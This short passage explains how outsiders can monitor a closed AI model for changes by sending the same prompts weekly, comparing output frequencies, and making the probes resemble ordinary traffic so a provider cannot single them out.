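Without public weights, outsiders can only look for changes. They can send the same prompts every week and test whether the output frequencies shift, but they can't tell whether a shift comes from new weights, a different temperature or a new filter. The prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognised them could treat them differently.
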